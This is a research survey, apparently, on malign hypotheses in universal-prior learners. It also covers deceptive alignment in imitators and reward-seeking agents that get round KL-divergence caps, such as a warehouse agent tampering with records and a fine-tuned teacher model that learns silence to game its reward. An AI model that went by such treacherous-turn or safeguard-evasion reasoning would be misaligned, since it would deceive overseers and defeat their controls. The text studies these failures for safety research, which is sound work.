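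None of these bounds limits what a malign hypothesis can do. In the regret theorems, the adversary is the environment, which chooses among the outcomes the true hypothesis allows. A malign hypothesis is a competing hypothesis in the learner's own class. A regret bound of 1,000 over a million rounds would also permit total failure in 1,000 rounds at any time. And because the true hypothesis guarantees the same value V in every round, a bad choice can ruin only the current round or episode, so this setting excludes irreversible catastrophes.

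A set-valued hypothesis could restore the imitator's veto if it stayed in the top set, but it might lose too much weight because it is imprecise. Suppose the learner scores "left has a probability between 40% and 60%" by its worst member, which gives each observed turn a probability of 40%. The malign hypothesis, with its 55%, does better on average. With equal prior weights, the true but imprecise hypothesis would leave the top set after about 150 answers, much sooner than the honest approximation did. Partial hypotheses might also have to be infeasibly detailed to guarantee anything useful. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano expected that a better bound on questions would require giving up realizability, and was "fairly uncertain" whether infra-Bayesianism could handle that.

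### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Christiano's civilisations gain weight because their bridge rules are short. Ordinary hypotheses need bridge rules because they have to predict the learner's inputs. In 2021 Kosoy and Appel proposed infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory in which hypotheses do not need separate bridge rules.

A physicalist hypothesis instead describes both the state of the physical universe and the outputs of computer programs. An operation called the bridge transform then determines which programs the universe runs. Roughly, the universe runs a program if its physical state depends on the program's output. This test only makes sense if the uncertainty about outputs is infra-Bayesian. With a single probability distribution, the transform gives the useless answer that nearly every program is always running.

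The learner finds itself by looking for places where the universe runs the learner's own program. Since the same test applies to every hypothesis, an attacker can't gain weight by supplying a shorter bridge rule. The learner's goals also have to refer to computations. If its goal were to make paperclips, each hypothesis would need a rule for recognising paperclips in its physics, and an attacker could exploit that rule instead.

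Kosoy and Appel presented this theory as a solution to such attacks but had not yet proved improved regret bounds for physicalist agents. About a year later, Kosoy reported little progress on the theory's open problems. The theory also removes only one source of the attackers' advantage. If a civilisation in a universe with very simple laws ran the learner's program, the hypothesis describing that universe would still gain weight from its simplicity.

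Kosoy considers the strongest objection to be that the agent's goals must satisfy a condition called the monotonicity principle. Roughly, the agent must never prefer that the universe run fewer computations. The destruction of the universe is then the worst possible outcome, and adding another world can never make things worse, however much its inhabitants suffer. Most people don't have such preferences, and every solution Kosoy knew of required accepting some strange philosophical claim.

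### Predictors that belong to their own class

A class that includes a predictor will usually also include a program that generates the sequence from Putnam's proof, which that predictor can never learn. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that programs can query to check whether a program's probability of outputting 1 is above a threshold p, even if that program uses the same oracle. It avoids the contradiction because its answer may be random when the probability equals p. The answer must be correct when the probability is above or below p.

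Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always answered "yes", the program would output 0, and if it always answered "no", the program would output 1, so either answer would be wrong. A reflective oracle avoids this contradiction by flipping a fair coin, which makes the program output 1 exactly half the time. Reflective oracles provably exist. No computer can run one exactly, but a program can approximate some of them with answers that converge.

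In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use these oracles to build agents that treat themselves as part of the world. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, so the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. The hypothesis class contains all computable universes and universes with several such agents. Since the true universe is in the class, the agents' predictions converge to the truth, even while they are learning about one another.

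Meulemans and colleagues also prove that such agents converge to behaviour in which each comes arbitrarily close to its best response, given its own beliefs. Those beliefs can include similarities between agents, so two identical agents may cooperate because each regards its own choice as evidence of what the other will do. Kosoy and Pathak still describe the grain of truth problem as open, despite progress with reflective oracles.

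This solves an accuracy problem but doesn't make the agents safe. Agents that predict one another perfectly can still have harmful goals, and convergence in the long run doesn't prevent a disaster before then. The class contains every computable universe, including those with Christiano's civilisations, and the prior still favours simple universes. The construction doesn't reduce the malign-to-true ratio.

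### Learning a rule that covers only some of the data

Reflective oracles can also help when the truth is outside the class. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, starts from a weakness that Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane found in 2011. They constructed a sequence in which every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, and used the Solomonoff predictor's own forecasts to choose the odd-numbered bits. The predictor never fully learns the repetition. At infinitely many even-numbered steps, its probability for the correct bit is below 1 by at least some fixed amount. Rescaling its probabilities to sum to one fixes this.

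Kusum proves that a predictor with a reflective oracle learns such rules, including probabilistic ones. After each history, a rule gives a lower limit l and an upper limit u for the probability that the next bit is 1. A rule with nothing to say about a bit sets them to 0 and 1. Let dₜ be the distance from the predictor's forecast at step t to the permitted interval, or zero if the forecast lies inside it. If a computable rule is true, then

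2 · E[Σ dₜ²] ≤ (K(l, u) + C) · ln 2,

where K(l, u) is the length of the shortest program for the two limits and C is a constant. The process that generates the data need not be computable, as long as it obeys the limits.

The proof uses a comparison hypothesis that copies the predictor's forecast when it lies inside the interval and otherwise moves it to the nearest limit. The reflective oracle ensures that this hypothesis belongs to the predictor's class, which it might not otherwise. It therefore has positive prior weight, which limits how much better than the predictor it can do in total. Whenever the predictor's forecast falls outside the interval, the comparison hypothesis does better on average, so the forecast can't fall outside too far or too often. The comparison hypothesis also avoids the penalty for imprecision in the driving example, because it copies the predictor's forecast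 whenever the rule allows that forecast.

In 2017 Kosoy proved convergence for a wider variety of partial hypotheses, using a forecaster designed for that purpose. Kusum's result applies to the reflective version of Solomonoff's predictor and also bounds the total error.

Like the classical bound, this one doesn't control when errors occur, so a rule that a driver never swerves wouldn't prevent the predictor from forecasting a swerve on the one occasion when it mattered. The theorem also gives no protection where a rule doesn't restrict the forecast, because every forecast is then inside the permitted interval, including one that a malign hypothesis controls.

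The feature that makes the proof work also allows a new kind of bad hypothesis, which copies the predictor's forecasts until some chosen step and then predicts the wrong bit. It needs no model of the world, and it loses no weight relative to the predictor before that step, however late the step comes. If its description takes 50 bits, its share of the weight stays at about 2^(−50), or one part in 10^15, which is too little to mislead the mixture. But an imitator with a threshold below that share would have to ask the demonstrator at the chosen step, and there is another such hypothesis for every other step with a short description.

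## 2022–2026: New arguments over how much weight malign hypotheses get

A veto or a vote can guard against malign hypotheses, but the number of questions it requires can grow with their share of the prior. In 2021, estimates of that share ranged from negligible to overwhelming. Later writers focused less on counting bits and more on the argument's premises, asking whether it needs the universal prior at all and whether agents inside a program could know enough to manipulate the predictor.

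### Kosoy's summoned mind

Mark Xu had partly blamed the danger on the strangeness of the universal prior. In a review of Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy uses a story to argue that the danger extends to other capable learners. Seven wizards summon an enormously intelligent mind and ask it to repair a weakness in their world. The mind soon masters the local physics, and the repair looks easy. But it also wants to know why it is the summoned mind rather than a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea, because its observations depend on who it is as well as on the laws of nature.

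The summoned mind studies which simple universes produce intelligent life and what the resulting civilisations tend to want, a subject Kosoy calls "metacosmology". It can't predict any one of these universes in detail, but it can estimate statistics for all of them together. It finds that many civilisations would simulate a world like this one from the summoned mind's point of view, so that minds in its position believe they are in such a simulation. The simulation hypothesis adds little to the mind's understanding of the local physics, but it explains why the mind is the summoned one, so the mind starts to serve the simulators.

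One commenter found it hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument of this kind, and was sure that none could motivate a person to stab a relative. Kosoy answered that metacosmology might look more convincing if it were the only explanation for the exact values of physical constants. The commenter then asked why an intelligent machine would accept the simulators' story if Kosoy, on reflection, would not. Kosoy replied that the conclusion depends on who draws it. The summoned mind has good reason to believe the story, but a milkmaid has much less, because simulators have little reason to target her. A machine and its users could reason equally well from the same facts and still disagree about whether they are in a simulation.

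Another reviewer defended the universal prior by arguing that, given enough data, it is guaranteed to predict as well as the best program in any computable world, so malign agents can't keep any long-term influence in such a world. On this view, malign hypotheses are a problem only where the guarantees fail, for example where the world reacts to the predictions. This argument is too reassuring for anyone who relies on a prediction at a particular moment, because the guarantees don't specify when errors will occur.

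### Steiner's count of bits

Charlie Steiner's 2022 post, which abramdemski lists among the variations on Christiano's argument, began as a defence of the universal prior. Steiner expected there to be too many complicated worlds for the agents in the few simple worlds to manipulate, but switched to the opposite view after estimating the lengths of the programs.

Steiner imagines an observer who finds a device that runs the universal prior exactly. Eighty years of sensation at ten million bits a second amounts to about 10^16 bits for a hypothesis to explain. Describing the Earth directly would take around 10^51 bits, roughly one for each electron, so a benign hypothesis is shorter if it simulates the whole universe and then points to the observer. The universe might take a few hundred bits to describe. If the observer is a simple computer, its design might take a few thousand. The pointer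 takes the most bits because, in a quantum universe with many branches, it has to pick out the right one. Steiner suggests that this could easily take 10^8 bits.

The manipulating agents only have to choose among observers who use the universal prior. If that happens only once in the history of our universe, identifying the universe is almost enough to identify the decision, and the agents save nearly all the bits the pointer would take. If every similar observer has used the prior, the agents have as many candidates to choose from as there are under the honest hypothesis, and their advantage disappears. The large saving in the first case also depends on the decision being nearly unique across branches. If people in many branches consult the prior with different data, the agents have to specify the branch too.

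Steiner was about 85% confident that the universal prior is malign but concluded that this doesn't matter for AI safety, because nobody has a device that runs it exactly, and practical methods, such as gradient descent on a network of fixed size, leave out programs they can't run. Steiner also argued that reasoning abstractly about the agents in those programs wouldn't give the agents much influence. Agents in a simple universe can still have complex desires, as we do, so it is hard to work out which bits they would want to change without simulating them.

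Kosoy's story is the best reply to this last point, because the summoned mind relies on rough statistics and never runs another universe. But those statistics would have to be quite informative. To change a prediction, a learner has to estimate which way most simulators would push it, not just know that simulators exist.

### How the programming language changes the weights

Every bit count in this debate depends on the choice of programming language. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, illustrates this with a string of ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. In a language with different basic commands, the second program can be shorter. Someone who used that language to define the universal prior could expect the next bit to be a 1.

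As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, changing the language changes the bound on total prediction error only by a constant. But a constant can decide which of two hypotheses has more weight. Suppose an interpreter for either of two languages takes 100 bits to write in the other. Switching languages can make any hypothesis up to 100 bits longer or shorter, so the gap between two hypotheses can change by up to 200 bits. In 2021 Michael Cohen estimated that the agents needed 66 more bits than a direct competitor. Switching languages in this example could put the agents anywhere from 266 bits behind to 134 bits ahead.

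A claim about whether malign hypotheses outweigh the truth is incomplete until it specifies a programming language, and nobody has shown that any one language is the right choice. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter called formally identifying "natural" universal machines the most important open problem, and probably also the hardest.

Neth accepts that any two versions of the universal prior almost surely converge as data accumulate. But the theorem doesn't bound how long this takes, so a treacherous turn could come first.

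Predictors that a computer can run may never agree. Putnam argued that each of them gives a probability of zero to some computable sequence, and different predictors can rule out different sequences. Neth applies a 2018 theorem by Nielsen and Stewart to this case. If one predictor gives zero probability to something that another gives a positive probability, the second must also give some probability to a future in which the two move towards complete disagreement as they receive the same evidence. Neth's paper is not about malign hypotheses, but the result affects any attempt to measure their weight in a practical approximation. Two teams that approximate the universal prior in different ways could get different answers, and no amount of data is guaranteed to reconcile them.

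### Whether agents inside a program could steer the prior

In August 2024 the blogger nostalgebraist asked, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, how the agents in Christiano's story, who are part of a computation, could study people who use a prior that no computer can run. They could only simulate worlds where people use some practical substitute. But a practical predictor has to favour programs that produce answers quickly, and a program that simulates galaxies before it predicts anything is extremely slow. The agents could therefore influence the universal prior without understanding it well enough to use that influence, or they could understand a practical predictor that gives them almost no weight.

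Self-simulation causes a further difficulty. Suppose the agents simulate our world, where a predictor is running the agents' own program. That inner copy runs more slowly than the original because the agents' computers must also simulate the rest of our world. If it runs a million times slower, the agents must live through a billion years to see their copy's thousandth year. If the predictor reads its output from that year, the agents learn this long after their own thousandth year, when they could have changed the output. They might guess that an output channel will stay in use, but to decide what to write there, they would have to forecast our distant future without simulating it.

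Nostalgebraist suspects that both difficulties stem from a general obstacle. If one candidate in a search understands the whole search well enough to steer it, the other candidates seem unnecessary, because consulting that one would be enough. The malign-prior argument requires that understanding the search well enough to steer it takes less power than running it.

The main reply was that such gaps are common. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals officials will trust and exploit the other nine's weaknesses without building a copy of the government. Another commenter objected that the other nine can do the same, so the plan works only for an expert who knows they are much better at it. The defender answered that this is an ordinary game in which some players are better than others.

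The discussion then moved to whether one can safely pretend that the agents compute the universal prior exactly. Nostalgebraist compared this to ignoring the thin layer of air next to an aeroplane wing, which takes up little space but greatly affects the forces on the wing. The agents' approximation of the prior would contain other agents with a coarser approximation, and so on, and nobody knows where this series leads. The defender pointed out that a chess program faces a similar regress when it models an opponent who is modelling the program, but can still play well by treating the deeper moves as random.

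A reflective oracle could make the self-reference exact, but its answers are sometimes random, and one commenter suspected that the agents could then send only noise. The defender replied that this happens only in special cases. If the agents have 2^100 possible actions and only two are consistent with the oracle's prediction, the outcome still conveys 99 bits. The participants agreed that they needed a formal model, which nobody had, to settle the question.

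Nostalgebraist also asked whom the agents would deceive. If everyone who consults the prior lives inside some program, would-be manipulators are as vulnerable to manipulation as their victims. Agents who all reason alike should see that they would be better off if none manipulated the prior, so none would. A commenter accepted that this could be the usual outcome, but thought some worlds might contain powerful agents naive enough to be worth attacking.

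### An argument without the universal prior

Three months later, David Matolcsi made the argument without the universal prior in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024). Matolcsi imagines a superintelligent Oracle that always predicts as accurately as it can. Humanity has to choose between fighting a neighbouring alien civilisation and accepting its unjust demands. People ask the Oracle how likely their President is to approve of each choice ten years later.

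By any normal calculation, humanity would win the war and the President would be pleased. But the Oracle reasons that simulating a short scene containing only an Oracle takes little compute, so there may be millions of simulated Oracles for every real one. The most likely reason to run such simulations is to influence real Oracles that reason this way. The Oracle also estimates that civilisations with values like the aliens' are more common than those with values like ours. It concludes that the simulators will probably show it a satisfied President if it recommends surrender, so it predicts that surrender will please the President.

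Christiano's version relies on the simplicity of the simulators' universe, while Matolcsi's relies on the number of simulations. Under the universal prior, one simulation in a place with a short description can have as much weight as a trillion scattered ones combined, because picking out any one of the trillion takes about 40 more bits. Matolcsi considers the two arguments otherwise the same, and uses the universal prior only because an Oracle in an infinite universe can't just count simulations.

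The Oracle and the people it advises can rationally disagree, much like Kosoy's summoned mind and the milkmaid. In Matolcsi's story, a farmer whose planet goes to the aliens protests that nobody would simulate a farmer's life in detail just to influence an Oracle, and the Oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed.

Matolcsi thinks the bigger mistake was asking for probabilities at all. A real decision may affect much of a universe, whereas a simulated one affects only what the simulators have set aside for it. Suppose there are a million simulated decisions for each real one, and each controls a billionth as much. The Oracle would almost certainly be in a simulation, but the real decision would still matter a thousand times as much as all the simulated ones combined. An adviser that weighted outcomes by importance would therefore largely ignore the simulators.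 Matolcsi personally follows this rule, and thinks there is a decent chance that a message of thanks will appear in the sky when the present simulation ends, but would not bet $100 on it because the money would then be worthless.

This remedy does not work for an unmodified sequence predictor, because the predictor outputs only a probability, with no measure of importance. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* suggested another remedy: refusing on principle to do what simulators want, so that they have no reason to run the simulation. Another participant answered that nothing marks a malign hypothesis as malign, since to the agent it is simply a belief about what will happen, and every method of choosing actions has to start from beliefs.

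### Wyeth's change of mind

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (April 2025), Cole Wyeth describes a change of view that followed conversations at a conference, particularly with Sam Eisenstat. Wyeth had thought that Christiano's scenario was not really an attack, because if the universal prior gives a lot of weight to our being in a simulation, perhaps we should take that possibility seriously too.

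The universal prior does not assume that a computer inside the world is making the predictions. It treats the data as a sequence that could come from anywhere, including the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. But anything making predictions about our universe is part of it. A benign hypothesis therefore has to use bits to specify that the data come from a predictor's sensors, even though this should be no surprise. Agents who already assume this can leave those bits out.

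Wyeth calls the agents' universe Adversaria and the predictor's universe Predictoria. Wyeth had objected that the agents' hypothesis also has to specify which planet to simulate, but now accepts that this takes fewer bits than an honest hypothesis needs, because the agents only consider planets with decision makers. The agents' hypothesis gets more weight if this saving exceeds the number of bits needed to describe Adversaria's laws. Wyeth doesn't know whether it does, but thinks the advantage can't be large. Adversaria's laws produce intelligent life, so an honest hypothesis could include them as a short definition of intelligence and use that definition to locate our planet.

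If Wyeth is right, the methods from 2021 become much more practical. If the malign hypotheses as a group lead by 10 bits, their combined weight is about 1,000 times that of the true hypothesis. For a true hypothesis of 1,000 bits, Kosoy's voting rule would then need at most about 3,000 questions, provided its other assumptions hold.

Wyeth also quotes an argument by Wei Dai in which Adversaria has the same laws as Predictoria and differs only in its starting conditions, so describing Adversaria doesn't require a more complicated physics. Each simulation run there could take about as many bits to specify as the real planet, and an advanced civilisation could run a trillion of them. The simulators could also stop a simulation some time after interfering with it and start a new one from an untouched history. The total weight of the simulations would then not shrink as the predictor saw more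 years without interference.

Wyeth replies that simulators would interfere only after pivotal moments, which have short descriptions, and that few moments can have short descriptions. Fewer than 2^20 descriptions are under 20 bits long, so in a history of 2^40 steps, at most about one step in a million can have a description that short. A predictor should eventually learn that it is not in this kind of simulation. But this could take many years, and the simulators might influence important decisions in the meantime.

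Wyeth still guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice. For it to be malign, Adversaria would have to produce intelligent life fairly quickly, because a program that reads its output at a very late time may need many bits to specify that time. Its inhabitants would also have to care a lot about influencing other universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. They might also have to coordinate with the inhabitants of similar universes, which would be hard if none of them can compute the universal prior.

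One commenter on the post proposed a computable alternative that gives equal weight to all programs up to a fixed length and running time. Its total error has the same kind of bound as the universal prior's. Another participant objected that the time limit would usually exclude our universe, which takes far too long to simulate. The predictor might instead find a more efficient learning program with its own prior and perhaps its own goals. This participant suggested paying $400 for a post explaining how error bounds rule out mesa-optimizers, though bounds on total error alone can't rule them out.

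### Cohen and Hutter on imitation

The most detailed case against the danger is *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, which Cohen and Hutter published in *AI Magazine* in 2025. They start from the premises that no human has ever gained total control over humanity and that very few who did would then accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and an advanced imitator will probably imitate people well. They conclude that anyone who predicts extinction from imitation has to justify every step very carefully.

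One critic objected that nobody knows what people would do with absolute power, because nobody has ever had it, and that some would surely subjugate everyone else. A defender replied that even a tyrant would rarely want extinction, because no one would be left to admire them. The defender also expected many imitators to exist at once, none of which would become all-powerful overnight. The simple argument has a more serious limitation, which is that it only addresses how well an imitator performs in general. A treacherous turn needs only one very bad imitation at the right moment, so Cohen and Hutter also have to show that a malign hypothesis is unlikely to control the output.

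In "Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe", Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter respond to six opposing arguments. One, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that a system able to imitate human planning must contain a planner, which would then try to control people. They answer that such a planner produces a plan as an intermediate result, but the argument doesn't show that the imitator would carry it out.

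### The Cartesian demon

Cohen and Hutter call Christiano's argument the Cartesian demon argument, after Descartes' worry that a demon might be inventing everything he saw. As in Cohen's 2021 estimates, they compare the agents' hypothesis with one that picks out important data directly, without agents.

Cohen and Hutter think the direct hypothesis is much simpler than the demon hypothesis. Both have to pick out an important and exploitable world, but the direct hypothesis defines it outright, while the demon hypothesis has to describe intelligent beings who search for such worlds and temporarily reproduce data from them. Intelligence alone would not lead the beings to do this, since they would also have to ignore what they would give up and the fact that they could never check whether it had worked.

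Cohen and Hutter also accuse Christiano of a mistake. His post suggests that the agents can improve on an honest hypothesis because locating the camera takes so many bits. They reply that the agents have to locate it too, which takes just as many bits. This is correct when the agents are compared with the direct hypothesis, which specifies the camera from the same short list of important places. It is less convincing when they are compared with the ordinary physical hypothesis, which has to specify the camera from among every location in the universe. Wyeth once made the same objection and withdrew it for this reason.

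As in 2021, the disagreement therefore depends on whether a direct definition of importance is shorter than a description of a universe whose inhabitants work it out. That question is still unsettled, and the answer could change with the programming language.

### Deceptive alignment in an imitator

Cohen and Hutter then consider a neural network that contains an agent with its own goal. Following Hubinger and colleagues, they suppose that the agent imitates people during training so that training does not change its parameters, then pursues its goal after deployment. They note that the original examples concern agents that learn from rewards, and that nobody has shown how those examples apply to imitators.

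The agent would need to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth, that training can change it, and that its later outputs will affect the world. But it has never seen its choices affect anything outside the network before the current computation ends. A simpler model, in which its environment is only that computation, fits its experience equally well and is all it needs to predict people.

A capable imitator would know a lot about computers and AI training, because people write about both. In a related argument, Cohen and Hutter answer that an agent needs more than this knowledge to plan. It also needs to know what would happen if it made choices that it does not in fact make, and a description of the Earth doesn't include this. Modeling the connection between the agent's possible choices and the outside world takes extra bits.

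They also doubt that the agent could survive training. Some other part of the network has to work out what a person would do, and the agent's only useful job is to approve the result every time. They argue that a constant could do the same job, so an ordinary preference for simplicity should replace the agent with one. They add that training would keep altering the agent's parameters, because an agent that can only approve or refuse cannot prevent it.

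That last step is less secure. If the agent already approves as strongly as possible, small changes to its parameters may hardly affect the network's output, and gradient descent would then hardly change them. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the argument is not conclusive and depends on the network's architecture. For example, the same parameters might serve both the agent and the part that imitates people. Even then, they expect the agent to deteriorate, much as a network that had learned to identify images and music would lose its skill with music if it then trained only on images.

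Cohen and Hutter conclude that regulators can safely treat imitators differently from agents that plan over the long term. Another critic doubted that capable systems would remain pure imitators, because a system working on a long project has to keep learning as it goes and might not learn by imitation.

The table lists the main positions and the premises they depend on.

| Who | Position | Premise |
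|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Malign hypotheses threaten any capable learner that frames its hypotheses in terms of its own inputs | Rough statistics about other civilisations can make a simulation convincing |
| Steiner | They dominate the exact universal prior in some important decisions but don't matter for AI safety | Practical learners ignore programs they can't run |
| Neth | No position on malign hypotheses, but prior weights depend on the language | There is no principled reason to prefer one universal machine |
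| Nostalgebraist | The usual argument may describe something impossible | Agents can't steer a search that is more powerful than they are |
| Matolcsi | Simulators could mislead any Oracle that people ask for probabilities, though this probably won't matter soon | Simulated decisions greatly outnumber real ones |
| Wyeth | The argument is coherent, but the prior is probably harmless in practice | The prior ignores the predictor's place in the world, which gives agents a small advantage at most |
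| Cohen and Hutter | Malign hypotheses are very unlikely to control an advanced imitator | Honest competitors are simpler because they don't need to contain an agent |

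## 2024–2026: Reward-seeking agents built on a predictor

Even if malign hypotheses have very little weight in an imitator, an agent built on that imitator can give them much more influence. Developers often train a predictor on human behaviour, then use reinforcement learning to increase the reward it earns. The reward only approximates what they want, so an agent that pursues it hard enough may find strategies nobody intended. A common safeguard limits how far the agent may depart from the original predictor. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen and colleagues, first posted in 2024) proves that this limit can fail even when the predictor is an ideal Bayesian imitator of people who would never misbehave.

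### Capping the divergence from an imitator

The safeguard uses KL divergence. If the agent's policy gives a sequence of actions a the probability π(a), and the imitator gives it β(a), the divergence is

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a)/β(a)),

added up over all sequences of actions. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Cohen and colleagues consider a cap on this total over the agent's whole lifetime.

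A cap of this kind tightly limits behaviour that is rare in the imitator. If the imitator does something with probability p, an agent that always does it uses up ln(1/p) nats. With a cap of 10 nats, the agent can't always do something that the imitator would do less than once in 22,026 times, and under any finite cap it can't do anything that the imitator would never do. Other measures, such as total variation distance, are worse. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. A cap of 1% on it would let the agent cause a catastrophe 1% of the time, even if the imitator copied a perfectly safe person exactly.

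The weakness is that the cap limits the agent's divergence from the imitator rather than from the person. Suppose a person never presses a certain button, and the imitator presses it 1% of the time. The imitator is excellent by the usual standard, since the KL divergence from the person to the imitator is only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitator has zero divergence from it and so stays within the cap, but the KL divergence from the agent to the person is infinite.

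### What an unprecedented event allows

The main theorem concerns an imitator that uses the universal prior and has watched trusted people act for some time. Take any event E that has never happened before. Once E happens, there is a policy whose expected reward exceeds any target v below the maximum, and whose KL divergence from the imitator is less than

K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) + d bits.

Here K(U) is the length of the shortest program for the reward function, and K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognises the event. The third term is the length needed to specify v multiplied by ξ, the probability the mixture gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for searching through plans.

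In the proof, every hypothesis in the mixture has a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens, then predicts that the person will pursue reward. The twin's program is longer by the number of bits in the formula, so it has a small fraction of the original's weight, and data from before E cannot change that fraction. The twins are a simple kind of malign hypothesis. They usually have far too little weight to mislead the mixture, but the agent can choose the behaviour they predict.

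Suppose an agent that runs a warehouse gets a reward of 0.5 per step for reporting stock honestly and 1 for tampering with the records. The person it imitates would never tamper with them. The imitator has two hypotheses. One is true, and the other predicts honest reports until the first power cut and tampering from then on. The false hypothesis has 2^(−20), or about a millionth, of the weight of the true one.

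After the power cut, the imitator alone would have about a one-in-a-million chance of tampering. An agent that tampers incurs a penalty of 13.9 nats at the first step. The imitator treats the agent's actions as part of the history, as a language model does with its own text, so that one action eliminates the true hypothesis. The imitator then predicts tampering at every later step, and the agent incurs no further penalty. Over 1,000 steps the agent collects a reward of 1,000 instead of 500, with an average penalty of 0.014 nats per step.

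Even a much lower cap gives little protection, because the agent can choose at random, at the moment of the power cut, whether to tamper forever or stay honest. A cap of 10 nats lets it tamper with 76% probability, 5 nats with 41%, and 1 nat with 9%.

The agent can also wait for a suitable event, because copying the imitator in the meantime incurs no penalty. More training data helps only by using up the simple events, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The step count alone supplies such events. After a billion steps, for example, the next power of two is step 2^30, about 74 million steps later, and the exponent 30 takes only a few bits to specify.

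A sufficiently tight lifetime cap would still work. Real reward functions and events might take hundreds of bits to describe, and the third term also grows, though slowly. If the mixture gave the history a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000), specifying a suitable number to within 1% would take about 27 bits plus some overhead. But a limit that looks tight at each step can be loose over a lifetime, since 0.01 nats per action adds up to 10,000 nats over a million actions.

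The theorem shows only that the cap permits nearly maximal reward. Whether that is dangerous depends on the reward. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could permanently secure maximal reward only by taking control of the process that provides it.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned an agent based on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified model wrote the student's. After each reply from the student, a second model scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (short pieces of text).

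Developers usually subtract a fixed penalty for divergence at each token. Cohen and colleagues could not find a penalty that worked. The agent either ignored it once it had found a rewarding strategy or never learned anything. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a set limit on total divergence over the whole conversation. They trained three agents with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned too little.

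The agents learned to stay silent, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and empty exchanges are so short that many fit into one conversation. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent used much of that on the first few silences, after which the base model predicted more silence. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more exchanges. With a limit of 10 nats, it couldn't also change the spacing, but it used nearly all of the limit on silence and succeeded some of the time.

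GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations without further training of either teacher.

| Comparison | Preferred the first teacher | Found the first teacher more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues also trained the agents further on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total allowance, which halved the average allowance per token. Silence remained about as frequent for the 10-nat agents and became more frequent for the 20-nat agents. This fits the warehouse example, where the agent uses some of its allowance once to change the imitator's expectations.

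They doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to a student who writes "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the 10-nat agent was more than 10 nats away from the human behaviour the model had learned from. But nobody measured this, and the training text may well contain broken transcripts with empty lines. The experiment also doesn't test part of the theory. The theorem relies on reward-seeking being simple to describe because the reward function is, whereas silence is simple whatever the reward function.

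### Replacing the mixture with a minimum

The proposed repair caps the agent's KL divergence from the 2021 imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in its top set assigns. As long as the true hypothesis is in that set, this minimum never exceeds the person's own probability of taking the action. Replacing the person's probability with the minimum in the denominator can therefore only increase the KL divergence, so any policy within b nats of the imitator is also within b nats of the person.

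In the warehouse, the true hypothesis gives tampering a probability of zero, so no finite cap permits it. If the false hypothesis is also in the top set, the minimum probability for an honest report is also zero, and the agent has to ask the person what to do. Cohen and colleagues cite the 2021 limit on queries as encouraging, but that limit applies to an imitator, and they do not prove one for a reward-seeking agent.

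The repair assumes that the person never does the particular things the designer fears, though the person doesn't have to be skilled or trustworthy in other respects. If the person does one of them even once in a million times, a cap of 14 nats lets the agent do it every time.

Nobody has a practical way to compute the minimum for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might be a step towards one, but they are reluctant to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant hypothesis.

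In a forum discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another answered that if we can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation, we can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. A reply argued that rewards can be extrapolated further, because we can judge that a machine has cured malaria even if it took steps no person would have tried. Cohen and colleagues partly accept this limitation and expect their method to allow only moderately superhuman performance.

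### An agent with a lot to lose

A different approach lets the agent maximise reward directly but makes it pessimistic about anything new. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are about its environment rather than about a person. The real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. After long experience of ordinary rewards, the agent believes that a new scheme could raise its reward only a little but might lower it a great deal.

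The agent has one or more mentors. At each step t, it calculates V, the highest expected value of any plan. A plan's value is a weighted average of its future rewards, in which a reward n steps ahead has γⁿ times the weight of an immediate one.

- If V is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the action.
- With probability t^(−1/3), a randomly chosen mentor takes over for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps, so that the agent can learn from what the mentor does.
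- Otherwise, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value.

A small suspicion is enough for the first rule. If the agent assigns probability p to receiving −L forever, V is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. If L is a million, a probability of two in a million makes V at most −1.

The universal prior supplies the suspicion. As in the theorem about the cap, every hypothesis has twins, but these predict −L forever once some simple event has happened, which makes the agent more careful. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

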